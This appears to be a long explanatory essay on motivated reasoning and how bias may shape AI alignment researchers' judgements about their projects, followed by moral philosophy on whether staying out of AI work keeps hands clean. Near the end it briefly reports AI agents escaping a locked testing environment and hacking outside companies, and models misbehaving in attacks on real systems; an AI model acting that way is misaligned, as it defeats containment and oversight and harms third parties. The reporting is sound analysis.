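Some researchers once feared a "backfire effect", in which reading evidence against a view makes people more convinced of it. Herd reports that the effect is real but rare. It appeared in research on beliefs about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but later researchers, including Wood and Porter in 2019, could not reproduce it even on fairly similar topics. This is a reason to be cautious about another of Taber and Lodge's results, that students' attitudes grew stronger after they read arguments on both sides. But the tendency to rate arguments more highly when they support a favoured conclusion has replicated well.

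A second disputed claim is that people who reason well are more biased, because they are better at defending what they want to believe. It comes partly from an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people interpreted the same numbers, presented as data about either a skin cream or gun control. Participants reasoned more accurately about the skin cream, according to the News Literacy Project (2024). Kahan and colleagues also reported that people who were good with numbers were more divided by politics than those who were not, which they called "motivated numeracy". Herd says this extra bias among skilled people has not replicated.

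That is only partly reassuring, because skill doesn't usually reduce bias either. Herd finds that intelligence, knowledge of the subject and professional skill don't generally protect people from bias, and that they help people defend mistakes as well as correct them. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the effects were strongest among the students who knew most about politics. Those students may have known more objections to the other side's arguments, which could explain why knowledge mattered there even though the result for numerical skill did not hold up.

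### Scientists judging their own methods

In an interview for Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan said that motivated reasoning can affect slow, deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions. He has also said that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they want, but most of the experiments above tested students or members of the public on subjects they did not study for a living.

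Psychotherapy research offers closer evidence, because the people who run a trial have often developed or promoted one of the treatments it compares. *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky and colleagues, 1999) measured researchers' preferences in 29 such comparisons. These preferences had a correlation of 0.85 with the results, so they could statistically account for about 70% of the variation. *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found a much lower average correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7%. It also found that the correlation tended to be higher when the meta-analysts already believed that researchers' preferences cause bias.

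Researchers disagree about why the therapy they prefer tends to do better in their trials. Leykin and DeRubeis (2009), in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research*, pointed out that this correlation does not establish bias. A researcher may prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it worked, so the therapy's quality would explain both the preference and the new result. Enthusiasts may also train their therapists better, so their patients would improve more, but the advantage would not last if other people delivered the treatment. Or they may compare their favourite with a weak version of its rival, perhaps without realising it.

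Munder and colleagues tested the first of these explanations in a 2012 meta-analysis. They included only trials that compared different forms of trauma-focused therapy, which they took to be about equally effective. If researchers simply preferred whatever worked best, their preferences should not have predicted the results of these trials, but they accounted for 12% of the variation. If the therapies really are equally effective, this is good evidence that something besides their quality affected the results. It doesn't show whether the cause was biased judgement, better training or a weak comparison, and the cause may differ between trials.

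Scientists can't tell just by introspection whether this has happened to them. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross reported that people think they are less susceptible to various biases than others are. Ditto and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a research website how biased they thought Democrats and Republicans were. Supporters of each party thought the other side was considerably more biased, although the experiments suggest that the two are about equally biased. The survey asked about the average supporter of each party, so it shows that people excuse their own group, not necessarily themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind*, Ditto and colleagues suggested that people may notice bias more easily in others.

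### Could different prior beliefs explain the results?

Some psychologists doubt that wanting a conclusion has much effect on how people judge evidence. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s showed that, in every supposed case of motivated reasoning, people might have reached flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more likely. Hahn and Harris (2014) compared people's judgements with formal standards of good reasoning, and they also question how well the evidence shows that people believe what they want to.

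A simple calculation shows the force of this objection. Suppose a study is either sound, and gets the right answer 90% of the time, or so flawed that its result is no better than a coin toss. A reader thinks each possibility equally likely, and is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. A sound study would then report a deterrent effect with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Suppose a reader who believes in deterrence thinks a study is as likely to be sound as flawed, and expects a sound study to report a deterrent effect with probability 0.82 and a flawed one with probability 0.5. If the study does report a deterrent effect, the reader should now think it sound with probability 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62%, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If it reports the opposite, the probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%.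 So someone who cares only about the truth can rate the same methods very differently depending on the result. Someone with the opposite belief would reverse the two ratings. This difference disappears only if the description of the methods is enough to settle whether the study is sound.

Many experiments use party membership as a stand-in for the conclusion people want, without measuring what they already believe. Little (2025), cited by Herd, proved formally that someone with no preferred conclusion but with suitable prior beliefs could give exactly the same answers. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, raise a similar problem about climate change disagreements. Someone who only wants to know the truth will still discount climate scientists' findings if they distrust those scientists.

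Baron and Jost objected that the experiments in Ditto's meta-analysis had measured rational updating rather than bias. Ditto and colleagues rejected the criticism in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), but they had accepted in their original paper that such explanations are very hard to rule out completely. They thought these explanations were less plausible when experiments used closely matched materials and asked participants about the quality of the evidence instead of its conclusion.

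Updating from prior beliefs is reasonable only if those beliefs were well founded. Herd objects that two equally intelligent people could follow the rules for updating perfectly and still disagree only because they met different evidence or friends first. Each would be assuming that their own starting point was better. For anyone relying on an expert's opinion of a new study, it may not matter much whether the expert was swayed by prior beliefs or by wishes, because either way the expert partly formed the opinion before reading the study.

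A few experiments separate the effects of wishes from those of beliefs. Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked participants what they already believed, and compared their ratings of a study's methods with the ratings people gave without knowing the results. Herd reports that participants rated the methods much lower when they disliked the results, and that preferences had an effect separate from that of prior beliefs. In a 2026 experiment, Hubeny and colleagues gave people a personality test, told them falsely that they matched a particular national character, and put them on a team such as "team France". The choice of country was random, so it was unrelated to what people already believed, but it still had a small but clear effect on their judgements.

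The card experiment also suggests that wishes affect how people judge evidence, but less clearly, because students may have doubted the rule as well as disliked it. Dawson and colleagues mention earlier research in which people did better at the puzzle when they had reason to suspect that the rule was false. A student told that people like them die young might have had such a reason if, for example, they had long-lived relatives with similar temperaments.

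Herd concludes that much of the measured bias probably comes from what people want, though not all. He admits that this judgement rests partly on his prior belief that a brain that learns from reward would reason this way.

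## What could bias alignment researchers about their own approach?

The experiments described above did not test alignment researchers on their own projects. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd expects bias to matter especially in this field because its researchers get so little feedback. He draws on a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who started from opposing views of expert intuition. They agreed that experts develop good intuition only when events follow stable patterns and the experts get enough practice and quick feedback. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but stock-picking and long-range political forecasting do not. Herd thinks broad questions about alignment and the future of AI also fail to meet them. For example, a researcher who expects a project to bring dangerous AI forward by one day will never learn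 whether it was ten.

### How small biases could add up

Herd expects biases in selecting, evaluating and remembering evidence to multiply from one stage of thinking to the next, and he counts the framing of a question as another stage. He illustrates framing with two estimates from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe and estimated the probability at about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares of MIRI listed three things that would all have to go right to avoid a catastrophe and put the probability of one above 90%. They disagreed about much more than the form of the list, but the form also affects the result. If a reader has no idea about any of the items and gives each a 50% chance, a list like Carlsmith's puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, while a list like Soares's puts it at 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

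Herd gives each stage a factor. For example, a factor of 1.12 for evaluation means someone gives welcome evidence 12% more weight than is justified. He then adds a second set of factors for social influence, since people also rely on trusted colleagues who have biases of their own. The table shows the first set, the combined total, and how the bias would change a belief that should have a probability of 50%.

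| Type of person | Framing | Selection | Evaluation | Memory | Combined total | A true 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works very hard to correct bias | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Selects evidence carefully | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical thinker | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 6.60 | 86% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 44.70 | 97% |

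The social factors are the same as the personal ones, except that Herd raises selection to 2 for the typical thinker and 4 for the person in an echo chamber. He multiplies all eight factors, then keeps only 70% of the excess over 1, because the biases won't always favour the same conclusion. He calls the second row his caricature of an average scientist.

Herd hesitated to publish these numbers and stresses how uncertain they are. He based some of the factors for selection, evaluation and memory on experiments, but he calls the framing factors a "pure wild guess" and had little evidence for the social ones. If we keep only the average scientist's personal factors for selection, evaluation and memory, a true 50% becomes about 56%, so most of the rise to 69% comes from the guesses. Selection is also hard to interpret for experts, who usually know the main arguments on every side already. On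 the other hand, Herd left out an effect he thinks is important. If two colleagues agree partly because one trusts the other, anyone who treats their opinions as independent counts the same evidence twice.

### How bias could reverse a verdict

In the invented project discussed earlier, a 10% chance of success and one day of acceleration gave a benefit of 0.01 percentage point and a harm of about 0.017, a benefit-to-harm ratio of 0.6. Suppose the team likes the project and, without noticing, doubles its estimate of the chance of success and halves its estimate of the acceleration. The benefit becomes 0.02 and the harm about 0.008, which raises the ratio to 2.4 and makes the project look clearly worthwhile.

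An error of this size is well within Herd's range. His factors apply to odds, and a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by 2.30, his factor for the average scientist, gives odds of 2.3 to 9, or a chance of about 20%. He gives no comparable figure for estimates of time, so the halved acceleration is only an assumption.

A critic who dislikes the project could make the opposite mistakes, estimating a 5% chance of success and two days of acceleration. The ratio would be 0.15, one-sixteenth of the team's. Yet neither side would have misjudged any quantity by more than a factor of two, and an outsider would struggle to show that either a 5% or a 20% chance was unreasonable.

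### Reasons to favour one's own project

Richard Ngo thinks many people in the field want to do something that feels important, and give special weight to arguments that justify doing it. In *What just happened?* he mentions the need to have an impact and the fear of wasting one's potential, and notes that the most influential jobs also tend to bring money, prestige and closeness to power. He says these were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

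He also describes how the job affected his judgement. In 2022 or 2023 he heard OpenAI's head Sam Altman argue that faster progress in algorithms would help with an overhang in computing power. Ngo now thinks he was "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value. He fully accepted this only after learning that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power. He also found that he had once downvoted a post by another alignment researcher, Adam Shimi, probably because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI. These admissions embarrass Ngo, which makes them more credible, but he is reconstructing his motives years later, after changing his mind about the company.

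Loyalty and fear of disapproval can also limit which arguments people hear. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism, and that it took months of internal argument to change this. The commenter also remembers that it was socially easier to echo a vague distrust of rival labs than to propose working with them on safety, but says the atmosphere later improved.

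Past effort gives people another reason to defend a project. A researcher who decides that a method did harm after working on it for years has to accept that those years were worse than wasted. Ngo suspects something like this in Paul Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF, and says he has to treat Christiano as basically defending his past self. The original version of that defence did not mention ChatGPT. The omission fits Ngo's explanation, but it also fits Christiano's stated belief that RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's success.

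Such motives can easily influence estimates of acceleration. There are many ways the future could go and the past could have gone, so someone who wants to justify a project can nearly always find a scenario in which it helps. One reader of Ngo's essay compared a common version of this to accounting fraud. People claim that a project's benefits would not have happened without their work, but excuse its harms by saying that somebody else would have caused them anyway. Another participant answered that counterfactual reasoning "cuts both ways". A critic could equally say that others would have produced the safety benefits and that nobody else would have made the advance in capability.

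Ngo compares many arguments about marginal effects to the reasoning of an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but buys anyway, planning to sell just before it bursts. The plan could work in principle, but most people who try it are fooling themselves, and their buying makes the bubble bigger. Ngo does not trust himself, or almost anyone else in the field, to think clearly about such cases.

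### Who gets credit for holding back?

In his reply to *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit thinks his Prague group might have grown and made its members richer and better known if it had pursued its unpublished ideas for getting more out of language models. In fact, the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money from 2023 to 2025, although its funding has since increased.

Ngo praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and later warned the public about AI. Kulveit pointed out that people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there. Someone who had the foresight never to join would have struggled to get noticed.

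One commenter objected that the choice should be easy. The commenter could very likely earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but cared much more about staying alive than about having a few million dollars. Kulveit replied that most people never experience the choice in those terms, because their beliefs gradually shift until the rewarded action seems harmless or even helpful. He added that intelligent people just produce better justifications. He thought he knew perhaps tens of people who could resist this in a sensible way.

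Giving credit for restraint is hard because anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant idea. One proposal was to post a cryptographic hash of each withheld idea, as proof of having had it, and reveal the idea once somebody else had published it. A reader who had considered doing this thought it wasn't worth the effort, since showing that an idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Ngo would still like a community that notices when people leave work unpublished or turn down job offers, even if that keeps the community small.

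Sam Marks, who defended much of Christiano's work, accepts that retrospective assessments have a related bias. Marks thinks they tend to favour action, especially action that brings more power to act, because the effects of doing something are easier to observe than the effects of not doing it. But the harms of action are easier to observe too. Critics can point to ChatGPT when they discuss RLHF, but nobody can observe the loss of a safety method that was never invented because a researcher was too worried to work on it.

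### Reasons to favour caution

Fear of blame can make people too cautious. Critics can see who published a safety technique that a company used to build a more capable model, but if a researcher abandons a project that would have prevented an accident, probably nobody will ever know. People in some parts of the field also think less of those who work for AI companies. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Ngo's essay, said that among the people immediately around him, having worked at such a company was "a pretty big hit to your reputation", especially for those who worked on capabilities. Another person from the same circle deliberately avoids being close to anyone who works at one. Other participants described a wider professional community in which company employees have more money and status than anyone else. A researcher's friends may therefore make acceleration seem more or less acceptable,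 depending on which group they belong to.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, can have a similar effect. Estimates vary, but people often give losses about twice as much weight. In the version of the invented project that brought dangerous AI forward by only 0.3 of a day, the benefit was twice the harm. A team that sees the lost hours as a loss and the improvement in safety as a gain may double the weight of the harm and conclude that the project isn't worth the trouble. Loss aversion can also make people less cautious. People who expect a large loss are often willing to gamble to avoid it, so a researcher who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain may become more willing to take risks. Most research on loss aversion concerns money, so its strength in decisions like these is a guess.

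Pessimism can also become part of someone's identity. Herd thinks people may be attached to seeing themselves as farsighted or "willing to look doom in the face", just as others may want to look forward to a bright future. Someone who has built a career and friendships on warning about AI has something to lose if the danger turns out to be smaller than they warned, or if research they condemned turns out to have helped. Kulveit, who shares the worry about AI, says that people who resist money and status often do so by letting the thought of doom overrule everything else. He compares them to people who avoid sex because they are afraid of hell, and thinks this state of mind is unhealthy and bad for conceptual research.

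Another commenter asked why some people were "so obsessed with getting more time", even when they would have to give up the means of using it well. The commenter argued that if everyone worried about AI had avoided work that might speed it up, companies and universities would still have made progress, only more slowly. Worried researchers would meanwhile have been outsiders with no influence over the companies, and too afraid of side effects to study how AI systems learn. People who want a delay could dispute each of these claims, but they may also be less inclined to ask what they would do with the time.

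Some people are less confident than their evidence warrants, though Herd guesses that they are a small minority. One of his readers took a short test of how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy and came out "quite underconfident". The reader remembered feeling that a lower number was safer. A researcher with that habit might give a good project a 5% chance of success to avoid looking foolish.

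### Suspecting each other's taste in science

People also tend to prefer research that resembles their own. Marks runs experiments on AI systems at Anthropic, while Ngo favours more theoretical work, especially agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an intelligent agent. In their exchange under *What just happened?*, each suspected that the other could not recognise real progress.

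Ngo had criticised Christiano for building RLHF when the goal was supposed to be more ambitious methods such as debate. Marks replied that skipping the simple method would be bad science. If a system trained through debate behaved well, researchers would need to compare it with one trained with plain RLHF to know whether the debate had helped or whether the human ratings alone explained the result. Marks also thinks practical applications are a good way to find out which discoveries are real. He argued that Ngo overrates people's ability to recognise progress through argument alone, which makes him vulnerable to intellectual fads. As evidence, Marks said that Ngo often praises interpretability, which many interpretability researchers consider full of shoddy work.

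Ngo answered that he admires particular early studies, not the typical paper. He thinks asking whether a method works reveals very little compared with investigating why something surprising happens. His example was Darwin, who studied birds and beetles that other people would have found mundane. He also said that he had started out on quite different research and gradually came to value agent foundations. He added that a wider field often takes decades to recognise a breakthrough.

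Each man's standard favours his own side. Marks's standard favours research with practical uses, which is also the research most likely to help companies sell AI. Ngo's makes it hard to tell when theoretical work has failed, because a lack of recognition may only mean that the work is ahead of its time. But this doesn't make either standard wrong, since simple comparisons have prevented many mistaken conclusions in science and important theories have sometimes gone unrecognised for a long time.

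The disagreement also affects their estimates of acceleration. If Marks is right, a project with an immediate application is more likely to improve safety, which may justify some side effects. If Ngo is right, the same project teaches researchers little and mostly helps companies. Marks asked Ngo to separate his claims about the harm done by alignment research from his views on how science works, but Ngo said he mostly could not.

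### Researchers who changed their approach

People can revise a favoured approach despite bias. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into comprehensible parts and working out how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrated on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and more urgent uses for interpretability had appeared. For instance, Anthropic's newest model was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people would learn less by reading what it wrote. The company also needed to investigate why its models had misbehaved, including in attacks on real computer systems.

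Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards specific problems on which it could measure progress.

Both teams had put years into the older goal, so past effort did not prevent them from changing course. Concluding that interpretability was a mistake would have been a harder test, since it would have threatened their jobs as well as their plans. Lindsey explains the change mainly in terms of usefulness for safety, which is a different question from whether the team's work speeds up AI. Methods that help a company monitor its models also help it sell them, so the new priorities may suit the team's employer better than the old ones did.

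Researchers can also change their minds in favour of the ambitious goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits the evidence that persuaded many researchers that networks hopelessly mix unrelated concepts, such as a famous artificial neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had been persuaded too, but now blames weak tools and ordinary faults in the design of that early image model. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer made sense at first, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after standard improvements to the design. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company with a stake in interpretability, where the new conclusion is welcome. However, other researchers can check the neurons themselves without knowing anything about Cammarata's motives.

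### What a charge of bias can prove

Ngo would like the community to treat appeals to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by being willing to criticise an employer in public. One participant agreed that rationalisation was probably common but thought this rule would do more harm than good, because it would demand too much conformity and rule out too many promising projects. The participant preferred people to reason about consequences as honestly as they could, even with some bias. The participant also argued that critics need to support a charge of rationalisation, which they could do by showing that an argument is too weak to have convinced anyone neutral, or that its author keeps changing it to reach the same conclusion.

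Discovering that a researcher is biased is a reason to give their recommendations little weight, but it is no reason to think the projects they recommend are bad. Suppose half of all proposed projects are good, and a biased researcher recommends 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. A recommendation from this researcher raises the probability that a project is good from 50% to only about 54%. The researcher's rejections are much more informative. The researcher rejects 5% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones, so a rejected project has an 80% chance of being bad. Similarly, outsiders have more reason to believe researchers who admit that their own work did harm, or that a favourite method has disappointed them, than to believe the same researchers when they praise that work or method.

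People who accuse others of bias can also be accused of it themselves. Ngo suspects researchers at AI companies of protecting their careers, and his critics can suspect him of wanting a dramatic story in which he saw the truth. He acknowledges that his money and prestige came largely from OpenAI, and says this should make people more sceptical of him and the strategies he recommends. If everyone involved has a motive, we can't work out who is right by pointing out motives.

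An argument can persuade people who have a motive to reject it. Marks has a strong incentive to defend work that people once justified with the overhang argument, but he still accepted Ngo's case against that argument.

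## Does staying out of AI work keep a researcher's hands clean?

A researcher who can't tell whether a project would do more good than harm may decide to leave it alone. That choice has risks too, though it looks safe because people rarely blame anyone for an advance they didn't make. If careful people stay away, less careful people will build AI without them, and a safety method that a careful researcher would have discovered may be missing when the world needs it. Some participants in the debate conclude that the researcher who stayed away shares responsibility for the result.

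This argument assumes that people are responsible for harm they allow in much the same way as for harm they cause, that somebody else is ready to do the work less carefully, and that a person who joins does nothing wrong if joining gives the better result. Philosophers argued about all three assumptions in the 1960s and 1970s, long before anyone applied them to AI companies.

### What withdrawal costs

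307th distinguishes three ways of slowing AI down. A government can restrict everyone, including people who see no danger. Companies can agree to halt together, though only those that worry about the danger are likely to join. Individuals can avoid AI work or keep their research to themselves. In the essay, 307th criticises the last of these and thinks it can only slow AI a little, since most of the field will carry on.

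That small delay would leave AI companies with fewer employees who take the danger seriously. The companies would also hire fewer alignment researchers, when the field already had more qualified applicants than jobs in 2023. Researchers outside the companies would have less computing power and less access to the newest systems, and the engineers who build those systems would be less likely to read their work. Secrecy isolates researchers further. 307th quotes someone who thought MIRI had been too reluctant to talk even to other alignment researchers because it feared its way of thinking would spread to OpenAI.

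Withdrawal could also make warnings about AI less credible. Governments pay attention to these warnings partly because they come from leading AI researchers, and the Center for AI Safety listed such people first among the signatories of its statement on AI risk. 307th argues that if everyone who worries about AI leaves the field, the remaining experts will tell any government considering a pause that it isn't necessary.

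A commenter thought this was at least partly backwards, because people may trust a warning more when it comes from someone whose salary doesn't depend on building AI, such as the professors Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. 307th answered that both men had earned their reputations by publishing capabilities research, which people worried about AI now discourage. The commenter expected the effect of that discouragement to take decades, too late to matter. Another reader pointed out that if many talented people refuse to work on capabilities, their refusal changes what the experts think, and they can earn money and respect elsewhere.

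One reader, who considers theory the best kind of alignment research, defended caution by comparing two possible mistakes. If the theorists are wrong but everyone follows their advice, experimental alignment research slows down, but capabilities research slows down even more. If they are right and everyone ignores them, the world gets faster AI in exchange for alignment research that helps little. The argument holds only if caution slows capabilities research more than alignment research. 307th's essay implies the opposite, because people worried about AI make up most of the alignment field but a small part of the AI industry. In a separate discussion, a participant put yearly investment in AI at over $600 billion and spending on AI safety at under $0.2 billion. On those figures, an extra $0.2 billion would more than double safety spending, or raise AI investment by about 0.03%. Spending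 is a poor measure of effect, though, since a small team can have a large effect, as the one that developed RLHF did.

307th also thought in 2023 that the first AGI would probably be built "with utmost caution by people who take AI risk very seriously". Later events count against this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Having many worried employees did not make these companies cautious enough to prevent such incidents, though they may still have been more careful than they would have been without those employees.

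### If you refuse, who takes the job?

Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued against taking even a safety job at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In Remmelt's view, safety researchers can't keep up with engineers who keep making the systems larger and more complicated, and safety methods help the companies sell AI. Competition also pressures safety researchers to do other work, and their presence makes the companies look responsible, which helps with recruitment and lobbying.

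A commenter under another copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* replied that if you turn down a safety job, "someone less qualified will" take it. The company would still look responsible, but its safety work would be worse and its staff less worried. The commenter thought even a capabilities job was probably worth taking, since somebody else would do the work about as well without the same concerns. Colleagues might also find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a member of the safety department. The philosopher Derek Shiller suggested that someone with little influence could still keep track of what the company is doing, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch, and report reckless behaviour. Remmelt thought this last possibility was crucial, because safety jobs might do good if employees exposed malpractice, but saw little sign that they would.

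A 2026 dispute over military funding raised the same question. A company advertised for alignment researchers to join a small programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It planned to choose six researchers and have professional engineers spend two weeks testing an idea from each. The science journalist Mordechai Rorvig objected that militaries are the worst possible users of AI, and compared the advertisement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. Rorvig thought AI should have firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace, and that aligning it with a military's wishes could make it more dangerous.

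One commenter answered that the military would build AI anyway, with help from fewer and weaker alignment researchers. The commenter argued that people who refused would bring about what they feared while "optimizing for the feeling of clean hands". Another pointed out that the money was for basic science, like an ordinary research grant.

The clean-hands reply assumes that better alignment makes military AI safer for the world. That is plausible for accidents, in which a system pursues goals its operators never gave it, but it doesn't address Rorvig's fear that a military will use an obedient system to do harm on purpose. The commenter also said that the military can't deploy AI that hides its goals or behaves unpredictably. If so, alignment research helps make deployment possible, and a shortage of willing researchers might delay it. A researcher who stayed out also wouldn't be fully replaced,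 because the programme wanted ideas that nobody else was testing, and a different researcher would bring a different idea.

### Is allowing harm as bad as doing it?

Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull them out. The doctrine of doing and allowing is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot defended a version of it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one of her examples, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release fumes that kill another patient who can't be moved. Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas, even though five people would die instead of one. She argued that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

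A safety project that might hasten a catastrophe has something in common with making the gas in Foot's example. The harm is unwanted, and the project may save more people than it endangers, but on Foot's view a larger benefit may not be enough to justify it. The comparison isn't exact, because the patient who would breathe the fumes gains nothing from the gas, whereas almost everyone whom faster AI endangers would also benefit from safer AI. A researcher who speeds up AI also usually does so through other people's decisions about what to build, so it isn't obvious whether the researcher does the harm or helps others do it.

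James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith.

The clean-hands argument depends on something close to Rachels's view. On Foot's view, someone who stays out of AI may have neglected a duty to help, but joining still requires a stronger justification than staying out. Even Rachels's example doesn't show that the abstaining researcher does wrong, because Jones wanted the boy dead and could easily have saved him, while the researcher has no such wish and doesn't know whether joining would save anyone.

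### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) contains an example much closer to the choice of whether to work at an AI company. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the family's situation is hurting his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

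Williams stipulates that all this is true, so a utilitarian, who judges actions only by how much good and harm results, should tell George to take the job. Williams disagrees. He objects to the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do, because it makes George answerable for his rival's zeal as well as his own conduct. People have convictions that give their lives much of their meaning. Williams argues that utilitarianism requires them to drop these convictions whenever other people's choices mean that doing so would produce a better result, and he calls this an attack on their integrity.

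Williams did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion example, an officer is about to shoot twenty prisoners but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams supposed the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denied that the answer was obvious. So his argument gives George's convictions weight without making them decisive. A researcher who believed that refusing the work would make human extinction much more likely could not justify refusing just by citing George's case.

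The argument doesn't always favour refusing, either. George objects to the laboratory's purpose, but an alignment researcher may have built a career around making AI safe, and joining a company might be a way to act on that conviction. George also knows from the older chemist who will get the job if he refuses and how that person will behave, whereas real applicants can't be certain of either.

In *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976), Williams discussed the accusation that people like George care mainly about keeping their own hands clean. He thought it was fair when someone's main concern is their picture of themselves as a person of principle, but that refusing to do something they think is wrong isn't enough to justify it. Rorvig's objection was about what armies do with AI, so on this account the commenter would need more than the refusal to show that the objection was about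 a feeling.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country shouldn't sponsor such research, but defends taking the job by saying, correctly, that somebody else would otherwise do it. Glover distinguishes this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

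Glover answered the claim about small contributions with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody could notice the loss of one. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but every bandit can say he did no noticeable harm. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total, even if his share is too small to notice. If a hundred alignment projects each brought dangerous AI forward by eight hours, the total would be about a month, although each team could call its own eight hours negligible.

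The bean example doesn't apply to a scientist who says that somebody else will do it, because if that is true, refusing won't reduce the harm at all. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences and accepted that we are responsible for what we allow. He took this excuse seriously but thought it often fails, because refusing has further effects, for instance on how other people behave. However, he was sceptical of Alexander Solzhenitsyn's idea that a person should refuse to take part in evil even when refusing changes nothing.

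Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference on its own. Suppose a dangerous system needs five specialists and eight take part. Any one of them could leave without stopping the project, but the eight together build the system. Ngo thinks something like this happened with ChatGPT, when alignment researchers each expected the others to go ahead, and he calls it "a colossal coordination failure".

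Parfit also warned against the opposite mistake. If four rescuers can save a hundred trapped miners and a fifth person is ready to replace one of them, that rescuer should leave if they could save ten other people elsewhere. They shouldn't stay on the grounds that each rescuer gets credit for 25 lives. Sometimes somebody else will do the job, and then it matters what else a person could be doing.

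### Can the right choice still leave dirty hands?

In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer imagines a political leader whose forces have captured a rebel who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings across the city. The leader believes torture is always wrong but orders it anyway to save the people inside. Walzer thinks the leader may have done the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong. He thinks a good person in that position would feel guilty, and he leans towards the view that they should also accept some punishment or penance.

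Walzer accepts that getting involved can be right, but denies that this leaves the person's hands clean. By his reasoning, someone who joins an AI company for good reasons should not treat the safety benefits as cancelling out their part in speeding up AI. They might owe the public an honest account of that part, or feel uneasy about getting rich from it.

Walzer's argument gives weaker support to the claim that refusing also makes people guilty. His leader holds an office with a duty to protect the city, so refusing to act would fail the people who depend on that leader. A chemist or programmer who has never joined a company has made no such commitment. A safety researcher already in charge of testing a dangerous system is closer to Walzer's leader, and might do wrong by leaving before the testing is finished.

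### How much does a replacement replace?

A careful researcher's replacement will rarely do the same work. In an invented example, a researcher in a safety job would reduce risk by 10 units and add 4 by speeding up AI. The person who would otherwise get the job would reduce it by 7 and add 3. Taking the job therefore produces 3 extra units of benefit and 1 extra unit of harm, a net gain of 2. A researcher who counts all 10 units of benefit, but only the 1 unit of harm that the replacement would not have caused, will wrongly calculate a net gain of 9.

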